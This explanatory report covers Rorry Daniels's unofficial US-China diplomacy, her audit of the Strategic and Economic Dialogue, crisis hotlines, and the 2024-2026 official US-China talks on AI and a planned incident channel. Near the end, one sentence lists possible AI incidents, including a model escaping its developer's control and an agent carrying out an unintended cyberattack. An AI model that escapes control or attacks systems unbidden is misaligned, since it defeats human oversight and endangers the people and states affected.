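# Rorry Daniels on US-China Track II dialogue over AI

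## Rorry Daniels's career in unofficial diplomacy

Rorry Daniels, a specialist in Asian security and US-China relations, spent years organising unofficial talks between Americans, mainland Chinese and Taiwanese. She did that work at the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP), a non-profit in New York. She later became managing director of the Asia Society Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank within the Asia Society, and a senior fellow of its Center for China Analysis. In 2021 she was a lead author of an audit of the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, the yearly high-level talks that Washington and Beijing held under President Obama.

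Her experience is relevant to artificial intelligence because the United States and China are trying to discuss it both officially and unofficially. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to resume government talks on AI during Trump's 2026 visit to China, according to *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution in Washington have also run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security for years. According to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), that dialogue survived periods of high tension, without much trust on either side, because both governments saw that AI could make unintended escalation more likely.

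There is no public record of Daniels organising an AI dialogue. As host of the Asia Society Policy Institute's podcast *Asia Inside Out*, she interviewed people who work on AI, including Leslie Teo of AI Singapore and Wilson White of Google, but those interviews don't establish her own position on AI. Her work is relevant for its method, because she ran talks similar to the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue on Taiwan, a subject at least as sensitive as AI, and wrote about what happened.

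### Who can promise what

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I means official talks between governments. Track 1.5 includes both serving officials and people outside government. Track II is unofficial and involves scholars, former officials and other experts, none of whom can commit a government.

A promise not to attack North Korea illustrates the difference. Donald Zagoria's *Multilateral Dialogue to Resolve the North Korean Nuclear Issue* (2005) records how Americans and North Koreans discussed such a promise. In June 2004 the United States had officially proposed giving Pyongyang provisional security assurances as soon as it began dismantling its nuclear programme, and permanent ones once it had eliminated the weapons. This was Track I diplomacy, in which the delegate who presents an offer speaks on instructions, and the government has to deliver if the other side accepts.

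A year later, with the official negotiations stalled, NCAFP and a North Korean institute brought officials from both countries to New York for a two-day Track 1.5 meeting. Officials from China, Japan, Russia and South Korea also attended, along with former US officials, congressional staff and scholars. An American participant repeated that the United States recognised North Korea as a sovereign state and had no intention of invading it, and a North Korean said he was "relieved" by some of what he had heard. Nobody there could conclude an agreement, but officials could restate policy, see how the other side reacted, and report back to their governments.

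Track II meetings take place without officials. A retired ambassador at one can say that, in her judgement, Washington would accept North Korea's demand for simultaneous steps, or she can draft principles that both governments might one day sign. She can do this because she represents no government, which also means the North Koreans at the meeting cannot hold Washington to anything she says or drafts. The most she can promise is to tell people still in office what she heard.

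Practitioners use the labels "Track 1.5" and "Track II" loosely. Zagoria called the North Korean meetings Track 1.5, while Kim, in a thesis on American diplomacy towards Pyongyang, classed the same series as Track II. NCAFP describes its Taiwan Strait channel as one among "scholars and officials" but lists it under Track II. It is safer to check whether serving officials attended a particular meeting than to rely on its label.

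### From the Forum to the Asia Society

At NCAFP, Daniels worked in the Forum on Asia-Pacific Security, the committee's flagship programme. Zagoria, a scholar of great-power relations who had advised the Carter administration, started it in 1996 with a shuttle trip between Taipei and Beijing, just after China and the United States had come close to war over Taiwan. He built that trip into a grant-funded programme with several high-level conferences a year, an annual tour of Asian capitals and occasional edited books, according to NCAFP's announcement *National Committee on American Foreign Policy Names Ms. Susan A. Thornton Project* (2019). From January 2020, Daniels worked under Zagoria's successor, Susan Thornton, who had run official US diplomacy in East Asia as acting assistant secretary of state for the region until July 2018.

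NCAFP credits the Forum with helping to bring about the "1992 Consensus", the disputed understanding on "one China" that opened the way to exchanges between Taipei and Beijing. The Forum began in 1996, so this cannot be right unless NCAFP is counting earlier work by Zagoria. NCAFP's other well-known claim, about the 2005 meeting in New York, has better evidence. Zagoria reported that American and North Korean officials who attended called NCAFP's role "decisive" in restarting the Six-Party Talks, the official negotiations over North Korea's nuclear programme. That account comes from the host, however, and the meeting predates Daniels's time at NCAFP.

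The Wilson Center's *Rorry Daniels*, a speaker's page, lists her as the Forum's associate project director when she spoke at a Washington event after the Chinese Communist Party's congress of October 2017. By 2021 she was deputy project director. That year the Sinica Podcast, a programme on Chinese affairs, introduced her as the organiser of the Forum's research and its Track II discussions on security and conflict mediation. According to the National Committee on North Korea's *Rorry Daniels*, her portfolio covered relations across the Taiwan Strait, US-China relations and the North Korean nuclear programme.

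Her published biographies do not say when she moved to the Asia Society, but it was between the autumn of 2021 and 2023. She was still at NCAFP when the Sinica episode went out on 23 September 2021. Asia Society's *Gen A* (2023), the event notice that gives this date, already lists her as managing director. ChinaFile listed her in both Asia Society posts in January 2024.

The new job was broader and more managerial. She took charge of strategy and operations for the institute's projects on security, climate change and trade across Asia, which leaves less time for running one small dialogue year after year. It is unclear whether she still holds the job. In early 2026 the institute described an episode of its podcast as her "final" one, while still calling her managing director. That may mean she was leaving the institute, or only that she was leaving the podcast. None of her published biographies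 mentions a later post.

### The dialogues

The Taiwan Strait talks are the best documented part of her work. According to NCAFP's *Navigating the Uncharted Strait*, they began in the aftermath of the 1995-96 crisis. Their basic form is a yearly three-way meeting of Americans, mainland Chinese and Taiwanese. In 2019 NCAFP said it was the only American organisation that held such meetings regularly.

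The three groups met in June 2016, then in New York in late March of both 2017 and 2018. About 30 scholars and former officials attended in 2018, according to NCAFP's *U.S.-China-Taiwan Relations* (2018). The committee dedicated that year's report to Alan Romberg, a long-time participant who died during the meeting. The Forum held a separate yearly conference with the Taiwan Affairs Office, which handles Taiwan policy for the Chinese government. At the June 2019 conference, Chinese and American experts discussed each side's policies and then the wider US-China relationship, according to NCAFP's *A Conference with the Taiwan Affairs Office of the PRC State Council* (2019).

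Daniels wrote one report in the series, *Avoiding a Taiwan Crisis* (Daniels, 2020), and it gives the closest view of her at work. It covers two meetings held online because of the pandemic, one in October 2020, before the US presidential election, and one in December, after it. Taipei Times (2020) described them as closed-door discussions among academics and former officials.

By the time of the October meeting, Chinese fighters had been crossing the median line, the informal midline of the Taiwan Strait, and Taiwan had sent up its own jets to meet them. Washington and Beijing had stopped talking. Mainland participants feared that the Trump administration might provoke a conflict in East Asia to help the president win re-election. They pointed to speeches by senior officials attacking the legitimacy of the Communist Party, the departure of the US ambassador and a rise in American military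 activity in the South China Sea. The Americans argued hard that a war with China would not help Trump at the polls, and said they had seen no sign of a change in US policy on Taiwan. Mainland and Taiwanese participants also disagreed about how to describe the situation across the strait. One mainlander called it "dangerous", while a Taiwanese participant preferred "dynamic and unstable".

By December, nobody raised the idea of a deliberate provocation. Daniels doesn't credit the October meeting for this. In between, Biden had won the election, and the two militaries had held official talks on crisis communication in late October. Either is enough to explain the change. The October meeting did get the fear stated aloud to Americans who could answer it, at a time when the governments were not speaking.

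The December discussion was more practical. Participants considered having Beijing and Taipei each give the other a list of what it could do to show goodwill and what it expected in return. They also exchanged modest reassurances. A Taiwanese participant noted that the authorities in Taipei had denied reports of US military overflights. A mainland participant pointed out that China's new five-year plan gave Taiwan little space and stressed peaceful development over reunification. Each side was telling the other how to read public evidence, which people can do without official authority.

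Daniels's main recommendation from the two meetings was that Beijing and Taipei find an authoritative way to signal their intentions other than moving ships and aircraft. She wrote that leaders' speeches sometimes served this purpose, but were too irregular and gave too little detail. NCAFP (2025) was still discussing the absence of formal channels between Beijing and Taipei. The Track II meetings have continued, and Thornton and Sparkman (2026), in *The Fragile Stability of Cross-Taiwan Strait Relations*, reported on the latest session in August 2026.

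Less has been published about the rest of her portfolio. The Forum often included participants from other countries in its talks on US-China relations. In May 2016 it hosted a day and a half of Track 1.5 talks in New York with American, Japanese and Chinese participants (NCAFP, 2016). Much of the remaining discussion of US-China relations took place in the Taiwan meetings, since any conversation about the strait soon turns to Washington and Beijing. The detailed public account of the North Korea work is Zagoria's from 2005. According to her biographies, Daniels managed this work, but without a conference report from her tenure, it is impossible to tell who met or how often.

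### What an organiser does

An organiser's most consequential decision is whom to invite. Daniels called her 2020 participants "authoritative", which in Track II means that they understand their government's thinking and that officials will return their calls. Brilliant outsiders would make the discussion livelier but would not provide a useful channel between governments. She also kept the same people for both meetings, so those who had voiced fears in October could revise them in December. To find future participants, the Forum runs programmes for scholars and analysts with five to ten years' experience, and often brings them into the senior dialogues later.

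Organizers then have to decide what to leave off the agenda. At the 2005 meeting, some participants wanted to add regional energy cooperation, and others objected that it would distract from the nuclear issue. In the Taiwan talks, the risk is that participants spend the whole meeting on grievances. NCAFP (2017) gives the mainland view, the Taiwanese view and the American role a section each before the recommendations. Daniels's two meetings followed a similar order over a longer period. Participants mostly spent the October meeting listing reasons for mistrust and the December meeting discussing what to do about them.

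Confidentiality lets participants speak candidly, and for some it also protects their personal safety. Daniels reported that mainland China had arrested Taiwanese professors, some of whom favoured closer ties with it, and that Taiwan's anti-subversion law made scholars there nervous about exchanges. Her group suggested that Beijing release the detainees and that Taipei clarify the law. In her report she identified speakers only as "a Taiwan participant" or "a Mainland participant". *Forum on Asia Pacific-Security's Track II Dialogues* (NCAFP, 2026) records that NCAFP invoked the Chatham House Rule for its May 2026 dialogues, which means that people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who else was there.

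The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025) came out of four days of off-the-record talks in Beijing. It is a consensus text with a list of both delegations attached. Governments can see from such a document exactly what named people from both countries could accept, but everyone has to agree on the wording. Daniels's format let her report disagreements in some detail, including the quarrel over "dangerous", but outsiders have to rely on her summary, with no transcript to check it against.

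The last task is getting the results to people who can use them. After one round of meetings in Taipei, Beijing and Seoul, NCAFP gave a public briefing in Washington, at an event advertised as the Wilson Center's *Security Challenges in East Asia*. The annual tour is used both to share results and to gather material. On one such trip, the Forum's delegation spent two weeks meeting officials, scholars and think tanks in four Asian capitals, and Zagoria then wrote recommendations for governments. Private briefings of officials are harder to trace. Daniels's 2020 report opens with a page of recommendations, plainly meant for a busy reader in government, but there is no public account of which officials she briefed or what they did with the advice.

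## Daniels's case for standing channels between Washington and Beijing

Daniels bases her argument for regular contact between Washington and Beijing on her study of official talks that she had no part in running. The Strategic and Economic Dialogue (S&ED) met every year from 2009 to 2016, and by 2021 many people in Washington thought it had been a waste of time. That May, Kurt Campbell, President Biden's chief Asia adviser, said the period of engagement with China had ended. In September, NCAFP and the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, published *Engagement Revisited*, a study of what the two governments had promised each other in the S&ED and what they then did. Daniels and Daniel Jasper of the Friends were its lead authors, according to Sinica Podcast's *The benefits of engagement with China, defined*.

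### How the dialogue worked

The S&ED merged two sets of talks from the George W. Bush years: economic talks led by the Treasury and security talks that the State Department ran below cabinet level. Under Obama, cabinet secretaries took charge of both. Thornton, who worked on China at the State Department at the time and later oversaw the study, gave one reason for the change in The China Project's podcast transcript *What the U.S. got out of China engagement through the S&ED*. She said Chinese officials were devoted to the economic talks, where progress came more easily, and Washington wanted them to take the harder security questions as seriously.

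The yearly meeting lasted two days. Thornton guessed that 100 to 200 Chinese officials flew in when the Americans hosted, and she remembered curtaining off the atrium of a Washington office building to make meeting rooms. Some of the most senior participants told Jasper that they got only a few minutes to speak, so lower-level officials did much of the work. Jasper said that when American officials got stuck, they took the problem to their cabinet secretary, who raised it with a senior Chinese leader, who then instructed the Chinese negotiators before the next round.

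The fixed date mattered too. Responsible Statecraft's *The evidence is in* (2021), which the magazine lists under Jasper's name, argues that a yearly meeting forced each government to decide what it wanted from the other and then negotiate over it in time for the meeting.

### What the researchers counted

The governments published a list of outcomes after each meeting. Daniels's team collected more than 900 outcomes from the lists for 2010 to 2016, and six researchers took about 150 each. They identified the commitments in each outcome and checked whether they were measurable. There were nearly 1,000 commitments in total, according to *Engagement Revisited* (2021), the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's announcement of the study. The researchers then searched public sources for evidence of what had happened, such as a new Chinese regulation, a signed agreement or emissions data.

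Some of these commitments were hard to judge. Daniels's example was a vague promise to strengthen cooperation in Africa's Great Lakes region. The team assessed such commitments using the best measure it could find. It recorded the results in two spreadsheets. According to NCAFP's *Strategic & Economic Dialogue Databases*, they list the text of each commitment, whether it was measurable or only "subjectively measurable", whether the team could verify it, and how much progress the team found, with sources.

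The researchers interviewed officials where they lacked public evidence, and the departments Daniels named were all American. Thornton spoke of "dozens of interviews", while Lew, in *Top-level China-US talks led to big gains in Obama years*, reported interviews with 10 American diplomats. Both may be right, since the team also spoke to people from the Treasury and the departments of Energy and Homeland Security.

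The main finding was that China kept "the vast majority" of its commitments, as Jasper put it in American Friends Service Committee's *Researchers find engagement with China yielded significant benefits to the United States* (2021). Neither that announcement nor the podcast discussion gives a percentage, which matters because the team could find no data on some commitments. If, hypothetically, the team could check 600 out of 1,000 commitments and found that China had kept 540, that would be 90% of those it checked but only 54% of the total.

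The people behind the study also had a stake in its findings. Thornton was overseeing an audit of talks she had worked on, and the Friends promote non-violence as a matter of faith. They put their data online and invited corrections, and their stake doesn't show that they got the entries wrong, but it does make a clear tally more desirable.

### What they found

The team reported gains in five fields: the economy, intellectual property, public health, climate and security.

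On the economy, China promised to raise domestic consumption and the United States promised to save more. Both governments also promised to reform the trading of over-the-counter derivatives, the privately negotiated contracts that had helped spread the 2008 crisis, and both did so. Jasper said on the podcast that China's consumption rose by about six percentage points. The National Interest's *Engaging China Can Produce Real Wins for America (and Avoid War)*, which presents the findings as the work of its writer's own team, gives a rise from 49 to 50 per cent of GDP. A different base year or definition might explain the gap, but a rise of one point would be much weaker evidence of success than a rise of six.

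It is also hard to credit the S&ED with calming the financial crisis, because the data begin in 2010 and leave out the 2009 meeting, when the crisis was most urgent. Jasper's interviewees said that talking to Beijing during the crisis had been critical, but Jasper was describing the Bush-era economic talks.

Thornton pointed to the specialist intellectual property courts China had set up, but conceded that closing one loophole often opened another. American agencies had trouble tracking China's trade and investment commitments even at the time. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, recommended clearer and more complete reporting on whether China was carrying them out.

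Public health has a more concrete record. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, the Americans supplied technical expertise, and the Chinese supplied resources and set up containment centres. Cooperation on infectious disease predated the S&ED, going back to the SARS outbreak of the early 2000s. On climate, Thornton called the dialogue "absolutely essential" to getting from the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009 to the Paris Agreement. Joint projects on carbon capture and environmental standards, she argued, showed Chinese officials how they could cut emissions, which made new promises possible.

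On security, the two governments trained Afghan diplomats together. They also converted nuclear plants from highly enriched uranium, which can be used in weapons, to a safer grade, first in China and then in other countries, mostly in Africa.

One of the results that most impressed Daniels was a smaller one, a real-time email link for dealing with possible satellite collisions. When the S&ED began, American officials worried that a US and a Chinese satellite might collide and scatter debris that could damage commercial satellites. If they saw a collision coming, all they had was a Chinese fax number. Daniels said anyone who had worked with China for long knew what it was like to fax a Chinese number and hear nothing back. Over several years, the officials involved got to know each other through the dialogue and replaced the fax number with the email link.

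The satellite link is good evidence for Daniels's case because it requires both countries to take part, so it is hard to argue that China would have set it up anyway. But its value is hard to measure, since nobody can count the collisions that an email prevented.

### Whether the talks produced the results

Drawing on the audit, Daniels argued in the announcement that a consistent process is the best way for the two countries to "cooperate and compete at the same time". Her case depends on three claims: governments keep the commitments they make in regular talks, the talks correct each side's misreading of the other, and rivals can use them to cooperate while still competing.

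Daniels herself raised the obvious objection to the claim about commitments on the podcast, which is that China promised only what it already meant to do. Her data can be used to rebut the charge that China habitually breaks its word, but not this objection, because China would also have kept a high share of its promises if the negotiators had picked easy ones.

The American promises show how serious the problem is. The US deficit fell by almost two-thirds over the period, and Jasper listed healthcare reform among the ways Washington had pursued long-term fiscal health, but Obama did not pass his health law to satisfy Beijing. China could likewise have kept its promises for reasons unrelated to the S&ED.

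Jasper granted that the study could show correlation but not causation. But he argued that even if China was going to change its rules anyway, American officials could shape the result because they got to see draft laws and comment on them. This seems right, though it is a weaker claim than saying the dialogue caused the change.

He also said that later events had shown what happens without the talks, because China moved away from American interests after they stopped. But a trade war began and attitudes hardened in both capitals at about the same time, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the dialogue. One of his own examples also weakens the comparison, since China gave its antitrust regulators much stronger powers after the S&ED had ended. He attributed this to momentum from the earlier commitments, but a critic could argue that China was reforming its monopolies for its own reasons.

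The best evidence that the S&ED made a difference comes from accounts of how it did so. Thornton described a US official who wanted China's support for a marine conservation area in the Antarctic but could not get a meeting. The Chinese coast guard had a say in the decision, and because it took part in the S&ED, the Americans were able to meet the right person and the two sides made progress. Thornton doubted that person would have felt safe meeting them without the leadership's blessing for the wider dialogue. This is one participant's anecdote, but it describes an obstacle that the S&ED removed, which a tally of kept promises can't do.

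Daniels did not want the old format back unchanged. The published lists gave every outcome equal weight, so that a vague principle counted as much as a signed agreement, and she wanted them sorted by type. She also wanted a way to close down talks that had outlived their purpose, something that came up in almost every interview. And she wanted officials to keep a map of who was responsible for what on the other side, because the two bureaucracies don't match.

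### Misreadings, and what rivals can share

Her evidence that dialogue reduces misperception comes mainly from those interviews. When the two governments discussed increasing air traffic between them, American negotiators arrived with a theory about what was holding the Chinese back, but the Chinese named different obstacles. Daniels said the Americans could then test this explanation, rather than simply accept it, and look for ways around the obstacles. Officials also came away knowing whom to call when something unexpected happened.

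This is plausible, and it doesn't depend on China keeping any promise. But the people reporting the benefit were American officials who had spent years on the process. Their accounts don't establish whether their Chinese counterparts came to understand Washington any better, which is at least as important for avoiding a war.

There is some evidence that rivals can compete and cooperate at once. The two governments and private partners jointly funded a clean-energy research centre, with rules to protect each participant's intellectual property. According to Daniels, it produced 44 significant research results between 2011 and 2015, even though companies stayed wary of sharing their most sensitive technology. Late in Obama's presidency, when relations were tense over Chinese hacking, the governments agreed that states should not steal corporate secrets for commercial gain. They reached that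 agreement outside the S&ED, but Thornton credited relationships that law enforcement officials had formed through it. She said that commercial intrusions dropped significantly afterwards, but admitted that China later stopped observing the principle.

The rivalry ended other cooperation. In one of the study's showcase examples, the two governments agreed in 2016 to help set up an African centre for disease control. The Trump administration pulled out over worries about what China would do with Africans' health data, and China went ahead alone.

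Some critics reject such cooperation altogether because, in Daniels's paraphrase, it helped America build its own "Frankenstein's monster". The audit can't settle that dispute because it was meant to document the benefits, and someone who thinks that joint research strengthened a dangerous rival will want to see the costs.

### Dialogues and hotlines

A standing dialogue differs from a crisis communication channel, which is an agreed way for two governments or militaries to reach each other quickly during an incident. The S&ED, a standing dialogue, met on dates known months ahead and covered subjects ranging from steel to national parks. A crisis channel has to work at short notice, on one subject, when both sides are alarmed. Washington and Beijing have had a presidential hotline since 1998 and a defence telephone link since 2008.

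Such a channel can bring fears of an attack into the open, as it did in the autumn of 2020. International Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022) traces the scare to July 2020, when a theory spread in Beijing that President Trump would attack Chinese outposts in the Spratly Islands, in the South China Sea, to help himself win re-election. A retired Chinese military official argued this in a popular article, citing the closure of consulates in Houston and Chengdu, Washington's new policy on the South China Sea, and American reconnaissance that he saw as preparation for war. Mainland participants in Daniels's October 2020 Taiwan meeting voiced much the same fear.

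By the middle of that month Chinese anxieties "had gone off the rails", according to Chad Sbragia, a former Pentagon official responsible for China. American officials could see this from Chinese statements, large military drills and the heightened readiness of Chinese forces. They told Chinese officials directly that no attack was coming. On 29 October a Chinese defence spokesperson publicly denied the reports of an attack and said that the United States did not intend to create a military crisis.

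This episode partly supports Daniels's argument, since the misreading developed after the regular talks had lapsed. But a yearly summer meeting probably would not have prevented it. Washington really had hardened its policy, and Chinese officials needed to know within days whether an attack would follow. Defence officials could tell them because they had a way to contact Beijing.

Such successes have been rare. In a 2020 memo for Brookings, Rush Doshi, a scholar of Chinese strategy, argued that the two countries had spent three decades building crisis mechanisms but made little use of them, including after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a US reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001. Doshi mostly blamed Beijing, which he said lacked interest and failed to follow through, and noted that China rarely used its hotlines with India, Japan,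 the Philippines or Vietnam either. He also criticised Washington as inconsistent, sometimes overeager for military contact and sometimes cutting it off.

Doshi's criticism weakens the case for hotlines more than the case for the S&ED, which Chinese officials attended every year. The Americans started the calls of autumn 2020, so those calls don't refute him. Still, Beijing took the message and repeated it in public, which is a form of follow-through. Doshi also saw reasons for cautious optimism. A stronger Chinese military has less to fear from revealing its weaknesses, and Xi, with firmer control over his generals, may be more willing to let them talk to Americans.

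He also wrote that the two countries appeared to have no mechanism covering space, which is hard to reconcile with the satellite link Daniels described. Perhaps the link had fallen out of use by then, or he didn't count a technical email address as a crisis mechanism. Either way, the link that Daniels singled out as a success had not become the kind of channel he thought the two militaries needed.

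People can misread each other even when a hotline works. International Crisis Group describes an unofficial exercise in which American and Chinese experts simulated the aftermath of China shooting down a US reconnaissance plane. The organisers told only the Chinese team that the shootdown was an accident. In the first call the Chinese said little about the cause because they assumed the Americans already knew. The Americans took this for concealment and began to wonder whether China had fired on purpose. The Chinese team explained only when the Americans asked directly. People who had dealt with each other for years might have asked sooner, so the relationships that Daniels values could make a hotline more useful.

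### The Chinese objection to guardrails

American officials often call these rules and channels "guardrails" that keep competition with China from turning into conflict. Many in China distrust the idea. Zhang (2024) wrote in *Challenges Ahead in Crisis Management* that Beijing fears guardrails will act as an "insurance policy" for the United States and encourage it to put more pressure on China.

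US ships and aircraft operate close to China's coast, while Chinese forces seldom operate near America's. If both sides agree on how to stop a collision from escalating, American commanders can operate near China with less worry, much as a driver takes more risks once he has insurance. Keeping them uncertain is one way Beijing discourages these operations. One Chinese analyst told International Crisis Group, "Don't come, and then it will be safe". The United States replies that the operations are lawful and that the danger comes from reckless Chinese interceptions.

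This disagreement can stop a standing dialogue from working, as well as a hotline. Since 1998 the two militaries have had an agreement to consult on safety at sea, usually once a year. The Americans want to discuss safe distances, while the Chinese want to discuss why the Americans are there. In December 2020 they did not hold a scheduled meeting because they could not agree on the agenda.

The kind of broad dialogue Daniels favours partly answers the objection, because it gives Beijing a place to complain about the American presence, which a narrow agreement on collisions does not. Thornton said Chinese officials had always preferred to discuss long-term goals and leave the details to their staffs. But Beijing could complain without getting the ships to leave, and nothing in Daniels's argument requires Washington to pull back.

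Zhang still thought China should talk. He called crisis management indispensable and wanted both governments to start by making better use of what they already had. He cited Taiwan as a recent example. Daniels had contributed to ChinaFile's January 2024 conversation on managing the aftermath of the island's presidential election, which Lai Ching-te won against Beijing's wishes. When Lai took office that May, China held a large military exercise around Taiwan, but no new crisis broke out between Washington and Beijing. Zhang credited the military contacts that the two sides had restored over the previous months. He may be right, but they had restored those contacts because both presidents already wanted calmer relations, and that wish would have helped even without the contacts.

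The contacts needed restoring because Beijing had suspended high-level military communication in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Washington has also let channels lapse. Most of the more than 90 between the two governments went dormant during Trump's first term, according to CSIS's *Don't Blink*. Doshi proposed that both governments promise to keep crisis talks separate from their other disputes and continue them when relations soured. In 2024, soon after military contacts were restored, arms control talks stopped again over US weapons sales to Taiwan.

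## Official US-China talks on AI and the Asia Society's part

The official talks on AI have never had a fixed yearly date like the S&ED's. When Presidents Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, they agreed to start the talks and to resume the high-level military contacts that Beijing had suspended the year before. The only session during Biden's presidency took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

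Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side in Geneva, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. A similar dispute had held up the military talks on safety at sea. The delegations issued no joint statement and announced no date for another meeting.

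Biden and Xi reached one understanding on military AI. In Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden's term ended two months later, and the two governments did not agree to resume talks on AI until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

### What the Lima statement covers

The Lima statement rules out letting a machine decide to use nuclear weapons, but Biden and Xi did not define the "human control" it calls for. They also called for a prudent and responsible approach to military AI, which commits neither government to anything specific. Each government published the understanding in its own account of the meeting, and neither signed a treaty.

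A decision to use nuclear weapons comes late in a long process. Satellites and radars pick up a possible attack, officers judge whether it is real, intelligence staff try to work out what the enemy intends, and advisers give the leader a set of options. These steps are part of nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, procedures and systems that leaders use to make such a decision and the military uses to carry it out. The Lima statement covers the decision itself but leaves open how much of the earlier work a machine may do.

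Early warning is the clearest example. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the alarm was false. If an AI system had been doing Petrov's job and had reported to Moscow with 98% confidence that the attack was real, Soviet leaders would still have decided for themselves whether to retaliate, with only minutes to do so. That arrangement would have complied with the Lima statement.

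AI used in intelligence work could also make nuclear war more likely, even if it made no decisions. If an American system became very good at finding China's mobile missile launchers, Chinese leaders might fear losing them to a surprise attack, and their commanders might want to launch the missiles sooner in a crisis. AI advice could also raise the risk. A model could rank a president's options and predict how the other side would respond to each. The president could reject the ranking, but would have little basis for doing so if aides couldn't explain how the model had reached it.

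Washington had already set itself a broader rule. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision. The Lima statement has no equivalent to the "informing" part, which covers at least some early warning and advice.

There is a case for the narrow wording. Militaries have used computers in early warning for decades, and a good AI system might catch a false alarm or give a leader more time, so keeping AI out of the whole process could make war more likely. A narrow promise was also easier to agree on, but that is a reason not to make too much of it, since neither government was known to be planning to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch. The Lima statement is therefore open to Daniels's objection about the S&ED, that a government can easily keep a promise to do what it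 already meant to do.

There is no obvious way to verify the promise. Satellites can photograph missile silos and inspectors can count warheads, but a computer that runs a program to advise a commander can also run one that acts without him, and its operators can switch programs after the inspectors leave. The United States and China would also have to give each other's inspectors access to their nuclear command systems, which neither military is likely to allow.

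James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said at a Brookings event in October 2026 that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that arms control negotiations need. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

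Even without verification, the two governments could describe their procedures to each other. An American official could ask, for example, who has to confirm a warning before it reaches Xi, or what Chinese officers do when they doubt a machine's assessment. The answers wouldn't prove that China was keeping its promise, but the Americans could compare them with Chinese exercises and doctrine. These exchanges would require regular meetings.

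### The agreements of 2026

At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, the two governments agreed to hold such meetings but announced few details, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Worry about AI had grown in both countries since April, when the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks.

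Officials discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during trade talks between Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) contains one sentence on the AI discussion. According to the Chinese news report *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (秦, 2026), a spokesman for China's commerce ministry later called it the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. The two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva, outside that mechanism.

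Responsibility for the AI talks had also moved from diplomats and security officials, who ran the Geneva meeting, to economic officials, who ran the one in New York. This could help the dialogue survive, since the economic half of the S&ED had been the easier one. It is less promising for the questions the Lima statement leaves open, since these involve military systems, such as early warning, that a treasury secretary doesn't run.

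Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the presidents had finished their summit without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had earlier announced plans for an incident line. The two governments then published what they had agreed, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both texts.

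The two texts differ slightly. The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and that the next exchange would take place by November. The Chinese government wrote that they had agreed to establish an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November. So the dialogue already existed in September by the American account. Both governments wrote that the countries had agreed to establish a communication channel for incidents, which did not yet exist by either account.

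The governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). It is unclear which channel officers would use if an AI system caused a dangerous encounter between two warships.

### Whether the dialogue and the channel are operating

Bessent described the plans in New York on 10 November, in a speech covered by ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He said they had agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. He also said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue.

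Trump and Xi met on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), Xi called for better communication to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not mention a session of the AI dialogue or the incident channel. Five days later, Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next exchange as scheduled for November. Abiri wanted it to cover what developers must do before they release a system.

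As of early December 2026, no report has surfaced that the November exchange took place or that the channel is in use, though officials may have met without announcing it. The dialogue has a name and a record of at least one conversation in New York, but the channel is publicly known only as an intention.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported in mid-November that officials had also not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), raises the harder problem of who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. If Washington set the threshold alone, Beijing would be accepting an American definition of a threat to national security.

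The S&ED's email link for satellite collisions dealt with an event that both governments understood and that either could see coming by tracking the satellites. By comparison, an AI incident could be a model that escapes its developer's control, a cyberattack by an agent that nobody meant to launch, or a false report that sends soldiers to the wrong place. Under Bessent's idea, as EconoTimes described it, each side would promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. A government would then have to admit an embarrassing failure to its main rival, possibly before it knew whether the rival had noticed.

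At the October event that China Daily covered, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, suggested "selective sharing" as a way to start without settling all this. The two sides would begin with limited information about incidents that worry them, including cases already in the news, and build from there. This seems sensible, since officials who had talked through a dozen public cases would better understand what the other side considers serious and would know whom to call. But both governments would already know about the public cases, so discussing them would not show whether either would report a secret one.

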